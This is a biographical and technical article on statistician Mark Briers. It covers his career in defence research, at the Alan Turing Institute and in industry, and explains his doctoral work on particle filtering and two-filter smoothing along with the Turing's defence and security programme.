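# Mark Briers: career and research from particle smoothing to defence data science and the NHS COVID-19 app

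## Career, academic posts and present role

Mark Briers is a British statistician who specialises in using measurements that contain errors to estimate quantities that nobody can observe directly. He is vice-president of research alliances for AI and robotics at the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford. He came to wider notice as director of the defence and security research programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and as lead scientist on the NHS COVID-19 app, which warned people in England and Wales that they had been near someone infected. He no longer works at the Turing. In 2022, when he already had a job elsewhere, he described himself as an honorary fellow of the institute.

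### From defence research to Royal Mail and BT

Briers began his career in defence. *Defence & Security at Turing* (2019), the University of Exeter's notice for a seminar he gave there, states that he worked in defence and security for more than 16 years before joining the Alan Turing Institute. He joined the institute in 2017, so he must have entered the sector by about 2001. He spent part of that time at QinetiQ, a British defence research company, and completed a Cambridge doctorate in 2007 while working there. In May 2019, Cranfield University and the institute jointly appointed him to a chair in cyber security (Jacob, 2019, *Cranfield joins forces with The Alan Turing Institute*). He later worked on the NHS COVID-19 app during the pandemic.

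By 2022 he had left for Royal Mail, the postal company, as Chief Data and Analytics Officer. The fullest account of that job is a DataIQ interview, *The most influential people in data and AI*, published alongside his entry on a trade list of senior data executives. Royal Mail had recently put him in charge of a new executive function for data, analytics and innovation, which he said took him to the executive board of a FTSE 100 company (one of the hundred largest on the London Stock Exchange). Speaking early in the job, he planned to spend the coming year giving more staff access to data, with training and rules for its use, building multidisciplinary teams, and producing analyses sound enough to support strategic decisions. He also told DataIQ that he believed Royal Mail was among the leading FTSE 100 companies in using data for strategy, though he was the executive responsible for that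 work.

Briers seems to have moved next to BT, the telecommunications company. The only description of his work there comes from his present employer, the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT). In an undated staff biography, *Dr Mark Briers*, EIT writes that he "led AI transformation across BT" and deployed AI "at scale", but gives no job title, dates or example of a system he put into use.

Briers probably joined BT around spring 2024. In a trade report for *BT Peoplewatch*, Purnell (2024) covered a change of data and AI leadership at BT Digital, the group's technology division, at the end of May 2024, after Zoë Webster had left. The article covers Briers as well as Royal Mail and QinetiQ, two of his former employers, which would be unlikely to appear in a story about BT staffing unless somebody had just arrived from there. It is less certain whether he took over Webster's post or a different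 one. Purnell wrote that she left behind "a legacy of AI adoption and foundations for scaling", so BT was past its first experiments with AI by then.

### The Ellison Institute of Technology

Briers's most recent move was to the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT), on this reading after May 2024. EIT is named after its founder, Larry Ellison, who also co-founded the software company Oracle. It has separate institutes for generative biology, plant biology, and AI and robotics, and smaller programmes that range from pathogens and immunity to economics and lithium-air batteries. It aims to turn its research into things people can buy or use. EIT's *New EIT team to pioneer plant science innovation*, for instance, presents the plant institute as a response to problems in the world's food supply.

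The AI & Robotics Institute works mostly on biology. Its goal, according to *Gillian Davis*, the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT) profile of one of its senior managers, is to make biological matter "computable and testable, at scale, and by any scientist". The computing part relies on biomolecular foundation models, which are large AI models that learn general patterns from molecular data. Scientists then adapt them to particular questions. EIT names two areas of interest, bacterial genomes and how enzymes fold and move.

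For testing, the institute is connecting such models to laboratory robots. A model proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. The institute also builds the data stores and computing systems for this loop. It collaborates closely with the University of Oxford, where it funds a centre for doctoral training.

Briers leads research partnerships at the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT), which describes the job as connecting its own teams with universities and industry so that research reaches practical use sooner. EIT lists him under Enterprise Operations, the shared services that also include finance, legal and IT, rather than with the leadership of the AI & Robotics Institute. This suggests that he arranges and steers collaborations while others run the laboratories. A head of research alliances might look after an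 arrangement like the Oxford training centre, but EIT does not connect him with it by name. These details come from EIT itself, which names no partnership that he has concluded.

The role fits how he described himself in the 2022 interview. He said he had often acted as a bridge between academic research and the real world, and that before taking any job he asked whether he would be among people he could learn from.

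### Academic posts and honours

Briers worked with universities throughout his career, mainly Imperial College London. According to the Ellison Institute of Technology, he has held an honorary position there for more than a decade, and in 2019 his title was Honorary Senior Lecturer. An honorary lecturer of this kind teaches and does research at a university while employed elsewhere. Briers taught modules on master's courses and co-supervised doctoral students. His teaching covered statistical methods for what the University of Exeter called a "Big Data environment", where there is too much data for standard techniques to handle comfortably. His research at Imperial dealt with statistical methods for cyber security. In 2022, while working full-time as an executive, he said he intended to keep teaching.

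An Imperial College London notice for a talk he gave while at the Turing lists his interests as scalable Bayesian inference, sequential inference and anomaly detection. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible explanation and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Sequential inference makes these revisions as each new piece of data arrives. Anomaly detection looks for departures from a normal pattern, such as a computer on an office network that suddenly behaves unlike the others. At about the same time, he was a co-investigator on Computational Statistical Inference for Engineering and Security, a research programme funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. According to CogX's speaker biography, *Mark Briers*, he also co-chaired the committee that steered the Turing's scientific direction.

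He was also a member of the Council of the Royal Statistical Society, the board of trustees of the British learned society and professional body for statisticians. According to the society's *RSS Council nominations for 2019* (2018), the Council then consisted of the honorary officers and 24 ordinary members, who served for four years, and the whole membership voted on the candidates. Briers was on the Council in July 2019. EIT now describes his service as past, but neither source gives the years it began and ended.

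His third affiliation, an older one, is with the Royal Commission for the Exhibition of 1851, which organised the Great Exhibition in London and has spent the profits on education and research ever since. Its early scholars included the physicist Ernest Rutherford, and by 2015 twelve people it had supported early in their careers had won Nobel prizes. Its Industrial Fellowships came much later. In *Supporting Technological Innovation in British Industry*, written for the Commission, Williams (2015) traced them to a common complaint among businesses in the 1980s that most of them lacked the resources for research into new technology, though they could see the point of it.

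An Industrial Fellow does research with a company's backing while working towards a postgraduate degree. The company should get a patent, a new product or a better process from the research. Under the terms in the Royal Commission for the Exhibition of 1851's *Industrial Fellowships Leaflet 2021* (2021), the Commission paid half of the fellow's salary costs, up to £25,000 a year, and the company paid the rest. The Commission also covered university fees and £3,500 a year for travel, gave the university department £10,000 on completion, and claimed no rights in the inventions.

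Briers's biographies give no dates for his fellowship, but he had finished it by July 2019, when the University of Exeter called him an alumnus of the scheme. The sums may have been different when he held it. The scheme is meant for people like Briers, a company employee who took a Cambridge doctorate, so the fellowship may well have supported his doctorate, but this is a guess based on the rules.

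The distinctions on record are the 1851 fellowship, the Cranfield chair and the honorary fellowship of the Alan Turing Institute. None of these biographies mentions a state honour such as an OBE.

### The estimation problem behind the research

Tracking an aircraft by radar illustrates the problem that Briers's research addresses. An air traffic controller wants to know the aircraft's position, speed and heading, which together make up its state. The state is hidden because the radar records only a distance and a bearing, and both contain errors, which statisticians call noise.

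Suppose a radar measures bearing to within one degree and sweeps the sky every ten seconds. At a range of 100 kilometres, a one-degree error shifts an aircraft's measured position about 1.7 kilometres sideways, and an airliner travels perhaps 2.5 kilometres between sweeps. With this much noise, joining one raw measurement to the next could give a sideways speed that is wrong by as much as the aircraft's actual speed.

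To do better, the statistician adds knowledge of how aircraft move. A state-space model describes a hidden state that changes over time and is observed only through noisy measurements. One part of the model gives the probable next state for any present state. For example, an aircraft flying north at a known speed will be roughly a known distance further north in ten seconds, with some allowance for wind and turns. The other part gives the probable radar measurements for any given state. Many problems outside radar have this form. In the NHS app, the unknown quantity was the distance between two phones, and the noisy measurement was the strength of a Bluetooth signal.

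Filtering means estimating the current hidden state from the measurements received so far. The filter uses its latest estimate to predict where the aircraft should be at the next sweep. The echo usually arrives some way off the prediction, so the filter combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. It then uses this new estimate to make the next prediction. The filter doesn't need to reprocess old echoes, because its current estimate already includes their information.

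Smoothing estimates the state at a past moment from measurements made before and after it. If an aircraft's echo at noon lies to the left of the expected track, the aircraft may have begun to turn or the bearing may be inaccurate, and at noon there is no way to tell which. Half a minute later, three more echoes have made the answer clear, and a smoother can correct the noon estimate. Because smoothing has to wait for later measurements, a controller keeping two aircraft apart needs the filter's estimate, while an accident investigator reconstructing the flight will prefer the smoother's.

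The noon echo also shows why the calculation can be hard. If the aircraft moves in a simple way and the errors follow a bell curve, a best guess and a margin of error are enough, and the Kalman filter, a standard method from 1960, calculates them exactly. But at noon the aircraft could plausibly be flying straight on or turning left. A single best guess would fall between the two tracks, where the aircraft almost certainly is not.

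Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, get round this by using many guesses at once. Each particle is one complete guess at the state, such as "here, at this speed, heading north-west", with a weight for how credible it is. A filter might use a thousand of them. At each sweep, the computer moves every particle forward according to the motion model, with a little randomness so that only some turn. When the echo arrives, the computer compares it with every particle and adjusts the weights. If the echo is ten times as probable under one guess as under another, the first guess's weight is multiplied by a factor ten times as large. At noon, 60% of the weight might be on the straight track and 40% on the turn, and the filter can keep both possibilities until later echoes make one clearly more probable.

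Without intervention, nearly all the weight ends up on a handful of particles after enough sweeps, and the computer wastes its effort on the rest. The usual remedy is to draw a fresh set at random in proportion to weight, which tends to duplicate good guesses and remove bad ones. This works well for filtering.

This copying causes trouble for smoothing. One could estimate the aircraft's past from the histories of the surviving particles, but after many rounds of copying, those particles all descend from the same few ancestors. The filter may then hold a thousand different guesses about where the aircraft is now but only one about where it was ten minutes ago. Briers worked on both filtering and smoothing in his doctorate, and smoothing required more than the ordinary particle filter.

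## Doctoral research at Cambridge and QinetiQ

Briers was a doctoral student in Cambridge's engineering department from 2003 to 2007. His supervisor was Arnaud Doucet, a statistician who had co-edited a standard book on particle methods in 2001. Briers's dates come from the university signal processing group's list of past members, which also shows that Doucet gave up his Cambridge lectureship in 2005, two years before Briers finished. Doucet's list of former students, at the University of Oxford, confirms the 2007 doctorate.

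The thesis appears under two titles. The Cambridge list gives "Robust Interpretation of Structured Information", while *Rao-Blackwellized particle smoothers for conditionally linear Gaussian models* (2015), a later paper in the same field, cites it as "Improved Monte Carlo Methods for State-Space Models". The cited title is probably the final one, because it matches the work Briers published and the description in his CogX biography. The Cambridge title may be a working title that nobody updated.

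Briers worked at QinetiQ in Malvern, Worcestershire, while doing his doctorate. The Ministry of Defence had formed QinetiQ in 2001 from the larger part of its research agency, and Malvern had been a centre of British radar research since the Second World War. Simon Maskell, who wrote several papers with Briers, worked in the company's Advanced Signal and Information Processing group. Briers gave the same Malvern address and probably belonged to that group.

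None of his biographies gives the dates he joined or left QinetiQ. A paper he submitted in June 2008 still lists the company as one of his addresses. The undated Cambridge list gives his next job as principal consultant at BAE Systems Detica, a security consultancy owned by the defence manufacturer BAE Systems. His time at QinetiQ was therefore only part of the 16 years he spent in defence and security before joining the Turing.

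The 2008 submission became the main publication from this period, *Smoothing algorithms for state–space models* (Briers, Doucet and Maskell, 2010). In the acknowledgements, Briers, Doucet and Maskell thank the Royal Commission for the Exhibition of 1851, which makes it more likely that Briers's fellowship supported his doctorate. They also name as funders the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Ministry of Defence, the latter through its Defence Technology Centre for Data and Information Fusion. Data fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one picture, so the ministry had an obvious use for better smoothing, though the paper has no military example. The paper first came out as a Cambridge technical report in 2004, and other researchers were building on that version before the journal published it.

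### Why the existing particle smoothers failed

A particle filter repeatedly copies particles, so its record of the past collapses to a few shared histories and only the recent part is usable. Briers and colleagues estimated that, with a reasonable number of particles, the usable part covers roughly the last 20 to 50 steps, or about three to eight minutes for a radar that sweeps every ten seconds.

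One remedy is to stop revising each estimate after a fixed number of steps, on the assumption that much later measurements add little. This is simple to program, but somebody has to choose the number. Too small a number leaves out useful data, and too large a number brings back the collapse.

Forward–backward smoothing runs an ordinary particle filter to the end of the data, saving the particles from every step, then works back through them and changes their weights. A particle at noon gains weight if an aircraft in that state would be likely to move to one of the states that the complete data make probable ten seconds later. The method uses all the particles saved at noon, including those with no surviving descendants.

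But the particles stay where the filter put them. Suppose that at noon 990 of 1,000 particles are on the straight track and ten are on the turn, and that later echoes show the aircraft turned. Reweighting can move nearly all the weight to those ten, but it can't add new particles on the turn, so the estimate for noon depends almost entirely on ten guesses instead of a thousand. Estimates for earlier times also suffer, because the weights at each step depend on the weights at the step after it.

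### The generalised two-filter smoother

Two-filter smoothing gives the later data a set of particles of its own. One filter runs forward from the first measurement and another runs backward from the last, and the smoother combines them at each moment. Write x_t for the hidden state at time t, y_t for the measurement at that time, and y_1:T for all the measurements from the first to the last. The standard formula is then:

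p(x_t | y_1:T) ∝ p(x_t | y_1:t−1) × p(y_t:T | x_t)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The smoother computes the left side, the probability of each state given all the data. The forward filter supplies p(x_t | y_1:t−1), its prediction from earlier measurements. The backward filter has to supply p(y_t:T | x_t), the probability of the present and later measurements if the state were x_t.

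The backward filter needs to spread particles over states, but p(y_t:T | x_t) is a probability density over measurements, so its total over all possible states need not be one and may even be infinite. For example, the backward filter starts with the radar's last echo, which measures distance and bearing. The echo shows roughly where the aircraft was, but it is equally probable whatever the aircraft's speed. If the model puts no upper limit on speed, p(y_t:T | x_t) has the same value over an endless range of speeds, and the total is infinite. Particles can't represent an infinite total because each one carries a share of a finite whole. Earlier particle versions of the method assumed that the total was finite, and they give incorrect results when it isn't.

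Briers, Doucet and Maskell's repair was to multiply the troublesome quantity by an artificial density, γ_t(x_t), which the user chooses:

p̃(x_t | y_t:T) ∝ γ_t(x_t) × p(y_t:T | x_t)

For the radar, γ_t could include a broad bell curve over plausible aircraft speeds. Absurd speeds then count for almost nothing, the total is finite, and p̃ is a proper probability density that an ordinary particle filter can follow backward through the data. Dividing both sides by γ_t recovers the original quantity, up to a constant. Putting that into the standard formula gives the generalised one:

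p(x_t | y_1:T) ∝ p(x_t | y_1:t−1) × p̃(x_t | y_t:T) / γ_t(x_t)

The smoother divides by γ_t because the forward filter already includes what the model implies about the aircraft's speed before any later data arrive. Without the division, the smoother would add a second, invented prior on the speed. Since γ_t cancels, it doesn't have to be accurate. In principle, any density works if it is positive wherever the later measurements leave a state possible.

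In practice the computer starts at the last measurement, draws particles, and weights them by γ_T and by how well they fit that measurement. It redraws them in proportion to weight, moves them back one step and repeats. To combine the two filters, it keeps the backward particles and gives each a new weight. It cannot multiply the two filters' weights directly, because a forward particle and a backward particle almost never have exactly the same state. For each backward particle, it multiplies the weight of every forward particle from the previous step by the probability of moving from that forward particle to the backward one, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the sum by the backward particle's old weight and divides by γ_t.

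### A mistake in stepping backward

The backward filter also needs a sensible way to move a particle back in time, and the obvious way is wrong. The paper shows this with a simple process in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. With a fraction of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the process is:

x_t = 0.5 x_t−1 + noise

Solving the equation for the earlier value does not give a realistic backward step, because it leads to values that the process practically never reaches. The solution is x_t−1 = 2x_t − 2 × noise, so the backward step would be N(2x_t, 4), where N(m, v) is a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Starting from 2, the expected earlier values would be 4, 8 and 16, reaching 2,048 after ten steps back. The process itself stays around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.15.

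The algebra is correct, but it treats the noise as unrelated to the value that came after it. A present value of 2 could have come from 4 with no noise, or from 1 with an upward push of 1.5. A value of 4 is very rare in this process, while pushes of 1.5 are fairly common, so the earlier value was more probably near 1. Bayes' rule accounts for this and gives a backward step of N(0.5x_t, 1), which drifts towards zero just as the forward process does. The generalised smoother produces this step if γ_t is the long-run distribution of the process, N(0, 4/3). The naive version in effect assumes that every earlier value was equally plausible beforehand. In *Fast Particle Smoothing* (2006), Klaas, Briers and colleagues call this a common mistake in the smoothing literature and discuss it in a section headed "An Important Warning".

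### Test results and cost

For their main comparison, Briers and colleagues used an artificial series that is hard to track. Each measurement is the square of the hidden state divided by 20, plus a little noise, so states of 10 and −10 both produce a reading near 5. The sign can be inferred only from how the series moves over time. They ran forward–backward smoothing and the two-filter smoother 100 times each on series of 50 steps, using the same forward particles for both.

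| Particles | Effective sample size, forward–backward | Effective sample size, two-filter | Average RMS error, forward–backward | Average RMS error, two-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34.8 | 47.2 | 90.14 | 41.34 |
| 100 | 67.7 | 94.3 | 86.40 | 41.66 |
| 500 | 327.9 | 472.2 | 81.12 | 43.56 |
| 1,000 | 645.2 | 940.2 | 83.36 | 39.73 |

Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted particles that would be as useful as a given set of unequally weighted ones. With 1,000 particles, it was about 940 for the two-filter smoother and about 645 for forward–backward smoothing. A high figure shows only that the weights are even, and evenly weighted particles can still be in the wrong place, so the errors matter more. The two-filter smoother with 50 particles had about half the error of forward–backward smoothing with 1,000. Adding particles barely helped the older method, as one would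 expect if its particles were in the wrong places.

The size of the errors is harder to interpret. In this model the hidden state seldom leaves the range from −30 to 30, so an ordinary error of 83 per step is not possible. The reported figures may be squared errors or totals over each run. The ranking of the methods is clear either way, but "half the error" could mean that the error at a typical step fell by less than half.

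The other tests were closer to applications. One used the smoother to help estimate the unknown parameters of a financial volatility model. Another used it to find when sudden shocks had disturbed the ground in a simulated seismic signal. Part of the seismic model could be calculated exactly, so the smoother used particles only for the rest, and 50 particles were enough to detect all the significant shocks in 250 measurements.

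Another test used a randomly drifting quantity whose movement probabilities cannot be calculated exactly but can be estimated without bias, meaning that the estimates are right on average. The two-filter weights still work with such estimates, but forward–backward smoothing also has to divide by these probabilities, and dividing by an unbiased estimate does not give an unbiased answer. Briers and colleagues therefore called their method the only practical algorithm for models of this kind, which may be a stronger argument for it than the error figures.

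One of the smoother's two main weaknesses is the choice of γ_t. If it sends the backward particles to a region to which the forward filter assigns low probability, the two sets hardly overlap and the combined estimate is poor. Briers and his co-authors suggest simulating the model many times without any measurements and fitting a few bell curves to the results. In the main test, they used many short simulations in one version and a single long one in another, and the errors were similar.

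The other weakness is that the method must pair every backward particle with every forward particle at every step, so the computation grows as T × N², where T is the number of steps and N the number of particles. A series of 50 steps with 1,000 particles needs about 50 million pairings. Forward–backward smoothing has the same problem, whereas the computation for an ordinary particle filter grows only in proportion to N.

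The formula also works without particles. The 2004 report derives it for the unscented Kalman filter, which instead uses a few chosen points and a Gaussian approximation. Briers later used an unscented Kalman smoother on Bluetooth signals for the NHS COVID-19 app.

### Smoothing with a million particles

The 2006 paper, *Fast Particle Smoothing: If I Had a Million Particles*, addressed the amount of computation that smoothing requires. Mike Klaas of the University of British Columbia led the work, with Briers, Doucet and Maskell among his co-authors. Klaas and colleagues complained that people often used filters where smoothers would have been more accurate. For instance, researchers tracking players in sports videos had the whole recording but estimated each position only from the frames before it.

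A million particles would need a trillion pairings at each step. The authors used a shortcut from gravity simulations, which have the same problem. These simulations can treat a distant star cluster as one mass rather than as individual stars. A similar approximation works in particle smoothing if the probability of moving between two states depends on the distance between them.

The computer sorts the particles into a tree of boxes, each divided into smaller ones. To find the combined influence of one box on a particle elsewhere, it calculates the movement probability twice, once as if everything in the box were at its nearest point and once as if everything were at its farthest. If the two answers are close, it multiplies their average by the total weight in the box. Otherwise it repeats the test on the smaller boxes inside. The user sets the acceptable error in advance. A faster version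 also groups the particles being influenced, so it compares one box with another instead of with a single particle.

With these methods, the work grows roughly as N log N instead of N². For a million particles, N² is a trillion, while N log N (base 2) is about 20 million, some 50,000 times smaller, although each operation is more complicated.

The experiment behind the title smoothed ten measurements with a million particles in about a minute. It used a related shortcut, the fast Gauss transform, which works only when the movement probabilities follow a bell curve. For the same computing time, the error was about a hundred times smaller than with exact calculation on fewer particles. The test case was easy, with only three dimensions and a model that a Kalman smoother solves exactly. The researchers chose it because they needed the exact answer to measure the error. They sped up the forward–backward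 smoother, so the headline figure doesn't measure the two-filter method's performance.

They compared the two methods on a harder series much like the one in the 2010 paper. The tree method made smoothing up to a hundred times faster, with errors comparable to those of the exact calculation. The two-filter smoother was clearly more accurate than forward–backward smoothing and gained more from the tree method, by a factor of up to ten. They had not expected it to be faster as well, and guessed that more of its particle pairs had negligible influence on each other, which let the computer skip more boxes.

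Their most practical example was finding the beats in a recording of "I Will Survive" by the band Cake. They wanted the single most probable sequence of beats, and for that problem the tree method gives exactly the same answer as the slow calculation. With 50,000 particles, the tree method took 2.53 seconds instead of 1 minute 46 seconds. The extra particles also improved the result, raising the probability of the best sequence from 0.53 with 1,000 particles to 0.87.

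### Later use

By the time the journal paper appeared, a group at Lancaster University had reduced the two-filter smoother's computation to the order of T × N by sampling pairs of particles instead of going through every pair. Briers and colleagues cited that work and noted that another form of random sampling could achieve the same reduction if γ_t had thick enough tails.

Their smoother became a standard reference for specialists. *Rao-Blackwellized particle smoothers for conditionally linear Gaussian models* cites both the paper and the thesis, and deals with the same partly solvable models as the seismic example. *On the two-filter approximations of marginal smoothing distributions in general state space* (2016), which covers two-filter methods in general, also cites the paper. These citations show that researchers in the field knew the method, but not how many people used it outside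 research.

Backward smoothing still requires a lot of computation, despite the 2006 speed-ups. *Backward Smoothing versus Fixed-Lag Smoothing in Particle Filters* (2026) describes computation that grows with the square of the number of particles as a severe limit on the method. It compares backward smoothing with the older fixed-lag approach, which stops revising estimates after a fixed number of steps. The tree methods do not seem to have become routine, perhaps because they are harder to program and require a suitable measure of distance between states.

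Researchers are still developing two-filter smoothing. *Two-Filter Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Smoothing for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) replaces the particles with a mixture of bell curves. It starts from the same problem that Briers, Doucet and Maskell addressed in 2004. The backward quantity is a density over future measurements, not states, which makes it hard to approximate when the system is non-linear.

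## Directing defence and security research at the Alan Turing Institute

In June 2017, ten years after his doctorate, Briers took charge of a programme at the Alan Turing Institute that brought academic data scientists together with Britain's defence and intelligence agencies. The institute was then two years old. It had started with data science and added AI to its remit that year (Alan Turing Institute, 2024).

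GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, had been involved with the institute almost from the start. In August 2015, it announced an agreement in principle to cooperate with the institute on training and research (GCHQ, 2015). The agreement covered data-analysis methods for "open access and commercial environments", which suggests that academics could contribute without handling secret material.

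Research Professional News reported that the institute announced the broader 2017 partnership on 28 June and named Briers as strategic programme director. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence were the main partners. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, and Joint Forces Command, which ran services shared by the army, navy and air force, also took part. The partners planned to work on data-science methods, intelligent data systems, securing cyberspace, and data privacy and trust.

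MI5, the domestic security service, was also a partner. The Stack reported, some time after May 2021, that MI5 and the institute had just revealed they had worked together since 2017. The public list of partners was therefore incomplete for most of Briers's time as director.

### The director's job

The Alan Turing Institute's *Programme Director, Defence & Security*, the 2021 advertisement for Briers's successor, gives the fullest description of the post. The director reported to the head of the institute, set the programme's strategy and was responsible for carrying it out. The director also maintained relations with the funders, represented the institute in public and looked for ways to use the programme's algorithms and software in government. Candidates needed developed vetting, the clearance for people who regularly see top-secret material. Briers's duties were probably much the same.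 The advertisement does not state who chose individual projects, so it is hard to tell which ones he chose.

The government contributed to the institute's research and expected better data science for its own work in return. Staff from the agencies worked alongside researchers from the Turing and the universities, and the government hoped they would take new skills back to their agencies.

By autumn 2021 the programme had three stated aims, according to a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge. They were to help defence and security agencies keep people safe, to protect the privacy and security of citizens, institutions and industry, and to help societies around the world benefit from new technology. Helping the agencies can conflict with protecting privacy, since better methods for finding patterns in personal data also make surveillance more effective.

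The programme's budget and staff numbers are not documented. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* gives figures only for the whole institute. The institute's income was £37.27 million in the year to March 2021, Briers's last full financial year as director, including £2.86 million from government contracts and £18.95 million from government grants. Defence money could have come under either heading, so these figures are little help in estimating the programme's budget.

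### A week on software flaws

The agencies could bring their problems to academics through the Data Study Group, a regular Turing event at which researchers spent a week on practical questions from outside organisations. Dstl's *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges* (2018) describes one such week, attended by about 70 researchers from British universities. Glen Hart, Dstl's technical lead, called the event "in effect, a data-centric hackathon". Dstl asked whether machine learning could find vulnerabilities in software, meaning mistakes in the code that an attacker could exploit, and its staff provided technical support.

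Dstl does not describe the methods the researchers tried, but a common approach is to train a model on code that experts have already marked as safe or flawed. The model learns which patterns go with flaws, such as copying a user's input into memory without first checking that it fits. It then scores new code, and people inspect the code with the highest scores.

False alarms are a serious problem because most code is sound. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 pieces of code are flawed, and a detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Fewer than one in fifty of the 5,085 pieces it flags will be flawed. A week is long enough to see whether an idea has promise, but probably not to solve a problem like this. Dstl expected the results to be used in practice and to show where it needed to do more work with the Turing. Dstl gave no detection rates, so the event is better evidence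 of how the partnership operated than of any gain in security.

### Statistics for very large data sets

The best-documented research project is Computational Statistical Inference for Engineering and Security (CoSInES), on which Briers was a co-investigator. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) was its main funder. Bristol Maths Research's *Christophe Andrieu and Anthony Lee win EPSRC grant* (2018) puts the grant at £2.5 million and names Imperial, Lancaster, Oxford and Warwick as Bristol's university partners. The plan was to develop general statistical methods, drawing problems mainly from engineering and defence. The researchers would work closely with the Turing, which already had large programmes in both areas, to get their results to users sooner.

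CoSInES ran from October 2018 to September 2023 under Gareth Roberts, a statistician at Warwick. According to the University of Warwick, Briers spoke on "Computationally intensive statistical challenges in Defence and Security" at the launch in November 2018. Several of the other talks were about Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In its notice for Briers's 2019 seminar, the University of Exeter listed "scalable MCMC" among the defence programme's activities.

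MCMC is a family of methods for working out which values of an unknown quantity the data support. A particle filter updates its guesses as each measurement arrives, whereas MCMC usually works on a complete data set. Suppose an analyst has n records of connections on an office network, y_1 to y_n, and wants to estimate θ, a set of numbers that describes normal traffic. If the records are independent once θ is known, Bayes' rule gives:

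p(θ | y_1:n) ∝ p(θ) × p(y_1 | θ) × … × p(y_n | θ)

Here p(θ) is the probability of each value of θ before the analyst sees any records. In the simplest version of MCMC, the computer starts at some value of θ and proposes a small random move, with steps in opposite directions equally likely. It divides the right-hand side at the new value by the right-hand side at the old one. If the ratio is one or more, the computer moves to the new value. If the ratio is less than one, say 0.3, it moves with that probability and otherwise stays where it is. Over a long run, the share of time it spends in any range of values approaches the probability of that range given the data.

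Every step uses every record, so with ten million records and 50,000 steps, the computer has to evaluate 500 billion probabilities. Computational demands like these force data scientists to use simpler models or approximate answers, according to *Scalable and Exact Data Science for Security and Location-based Data* (2018), the description of a separate research project on security data.

Using a random 1% of the records at each step would cut the work a hundredfold. But the ratio would be a noisy estimate, and the usual rule for accepting moves would no longer lead to the right answer. The computer would accept too many bad moves, and the result would tend to look more uncertain than it should.

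At the launch, Paul Fearnhead, a statistician at Lancaster, spoke about continuous-time MCMC, which offers a way round this. The computer follows a straight line through the possible values of θ and changes direction at random moments, more often when it is heading towards less probable values. The rate of turning depends on a sum over all n records, which the computer can estimate by picking one record at random and multiplying its contribution by n. These estimates are right on average, and methods of this type can use them and still reach the exact answer in the long run. But noisy estimates cause extra turns, so the computer explores more slowly.

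Murray Pollock of Warwick spoke about data held in several places. In principle, each holder can analyse its own records and share only its results for the parameter θ, which a further calculation then combines. This could suit security work, where one organisation may be unable to share its records with another.

Other people developed these methods. Briers's documented contributions to CoSInES are serving as co-investigator and giving a talk on the problems that defence could offer to statisticians.

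The Exeter notice also lists security in the cloud and Arabic sentiment analysis, but gives no details of either project. Cloud security means protecting data and programs on computers that somebody else owns. Sentiment analysis sorts text by the attitude it expresses, such as favourable or hostile. This is harder in Arabic than in English because writers usually leave out short vowels, attach pronouns and prepositions to other words, and often use regional dialects online. A system trained on newspaper Arabic may therefore do badly on social media posts.

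### The Cranfield chair and public statements

Briers remained director at the Turing when he took up the Cranfield chair in May 2019. The two institutions wanted the joint appointment to align their research and teaching on AI for defence and security. Jacob reported that Briers would divide his time between the Turing's London headquarters and Cranfield's secure site at Shrivenham. Cranfield already taught master's courses in subjects such as military operational research. Its pro-vice-chancellor for defence and security, Mark Richardson, hoped the appointment would help with a shortage of people skilled in data science and AI, but there are no figures on whether it did.

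In one of his few published remarks on the purpose of the work, Briers said at the time that he hoped to work on cyber security, national security and modern slavery. Later that month he was due to open a national security science forum in Canberra with a keynote on "Artificial Intelligence and Conflict", but only the title is on record. In the abstract for an earlier talk at Imperial College London, he described defence and security as a sector that has always been rich in data and has produced many scientific advances over 30 years. The talk was to cover the main methods and the research challenges.

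None of these statements contains an opinion on autonomous weapons, surveillance or other risks of military AI. He does not seem to discuss them in any available interview or parliamentary evidence, so his views on them are unknown.

### Criticism of the defence work

Campaigners criticised the Turing's military connections soon after Briers left. In *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities*, Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues (2022) examined 13 institutions, including the Turing and Cranfield, with links to the Ministry of Defence and arms companies. They wrote for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty to restrict weapons that can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Between July 2021 and March 2022, a network of student fellows searched public information on research projects and interviewed researchers, university representatives and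 student bodies. They found 65 research programmes whose results might contribute to such weapons, if only indirectly, and concluded that the institutions' ethical rules and safeguards were inadequate.

Griffiths and colleagues gave their highest risk rating to military research on weapons, targeting or tactics such as swarming. Their medium rating could apply to civilian work, such as software for self-driving cars, if nothing prevented its later use in weapons, so the figure of 65 is not a count of weapons projects. They acknowledged that their information was often limited and said they were not accusing every project of currently contributing to weapons. General statistical methods are especially hard to rate this way. The tracking methods in Briers's doctorate, for instance, could be used in air traffic control or in a missile system. The complaint about safeguards is stronger because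 it does not depend on how individual projects are classified.

The Turing does not appear to have published a reply. However, in May 2020, while Briers was director, it had appointed Mariarosaria Taddeo, a specialist in cyber security and digital ethics, to lead a two-year project on the ethics of defence AI (Oxford Internet Institute, *The Turing appoints Dstl Ethics Fellow Mariarosaria Taddeo*, 2020). The campaigners were worried that someone might use the Turing's research in a weapon, and the project would not by itself have prevented that.

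### Departure and the programme since 2022

Briers, who also worked on the NHS COVID-19 app for part of his tenure, left the directorship between March 2021 and January 2022. He was still listed as Programme Director in slides from March 2021. The institute was advertising his post by that summer, with a closing date of 11 July, so he had probably left or decided to leave by then. His successor, Tim Watson, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, took over in January 2022, according to the Alan Turing Institute. It is unclear whether anyone ran the programme in between.

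Watson took over the institute's defence work in February 2024, a move described in Loughborough University's *Tim Watson named as Alan Turing Institute Director*. Under him, defence became one of the institute's "grand challenges", the large problems around which it reorganised its research.

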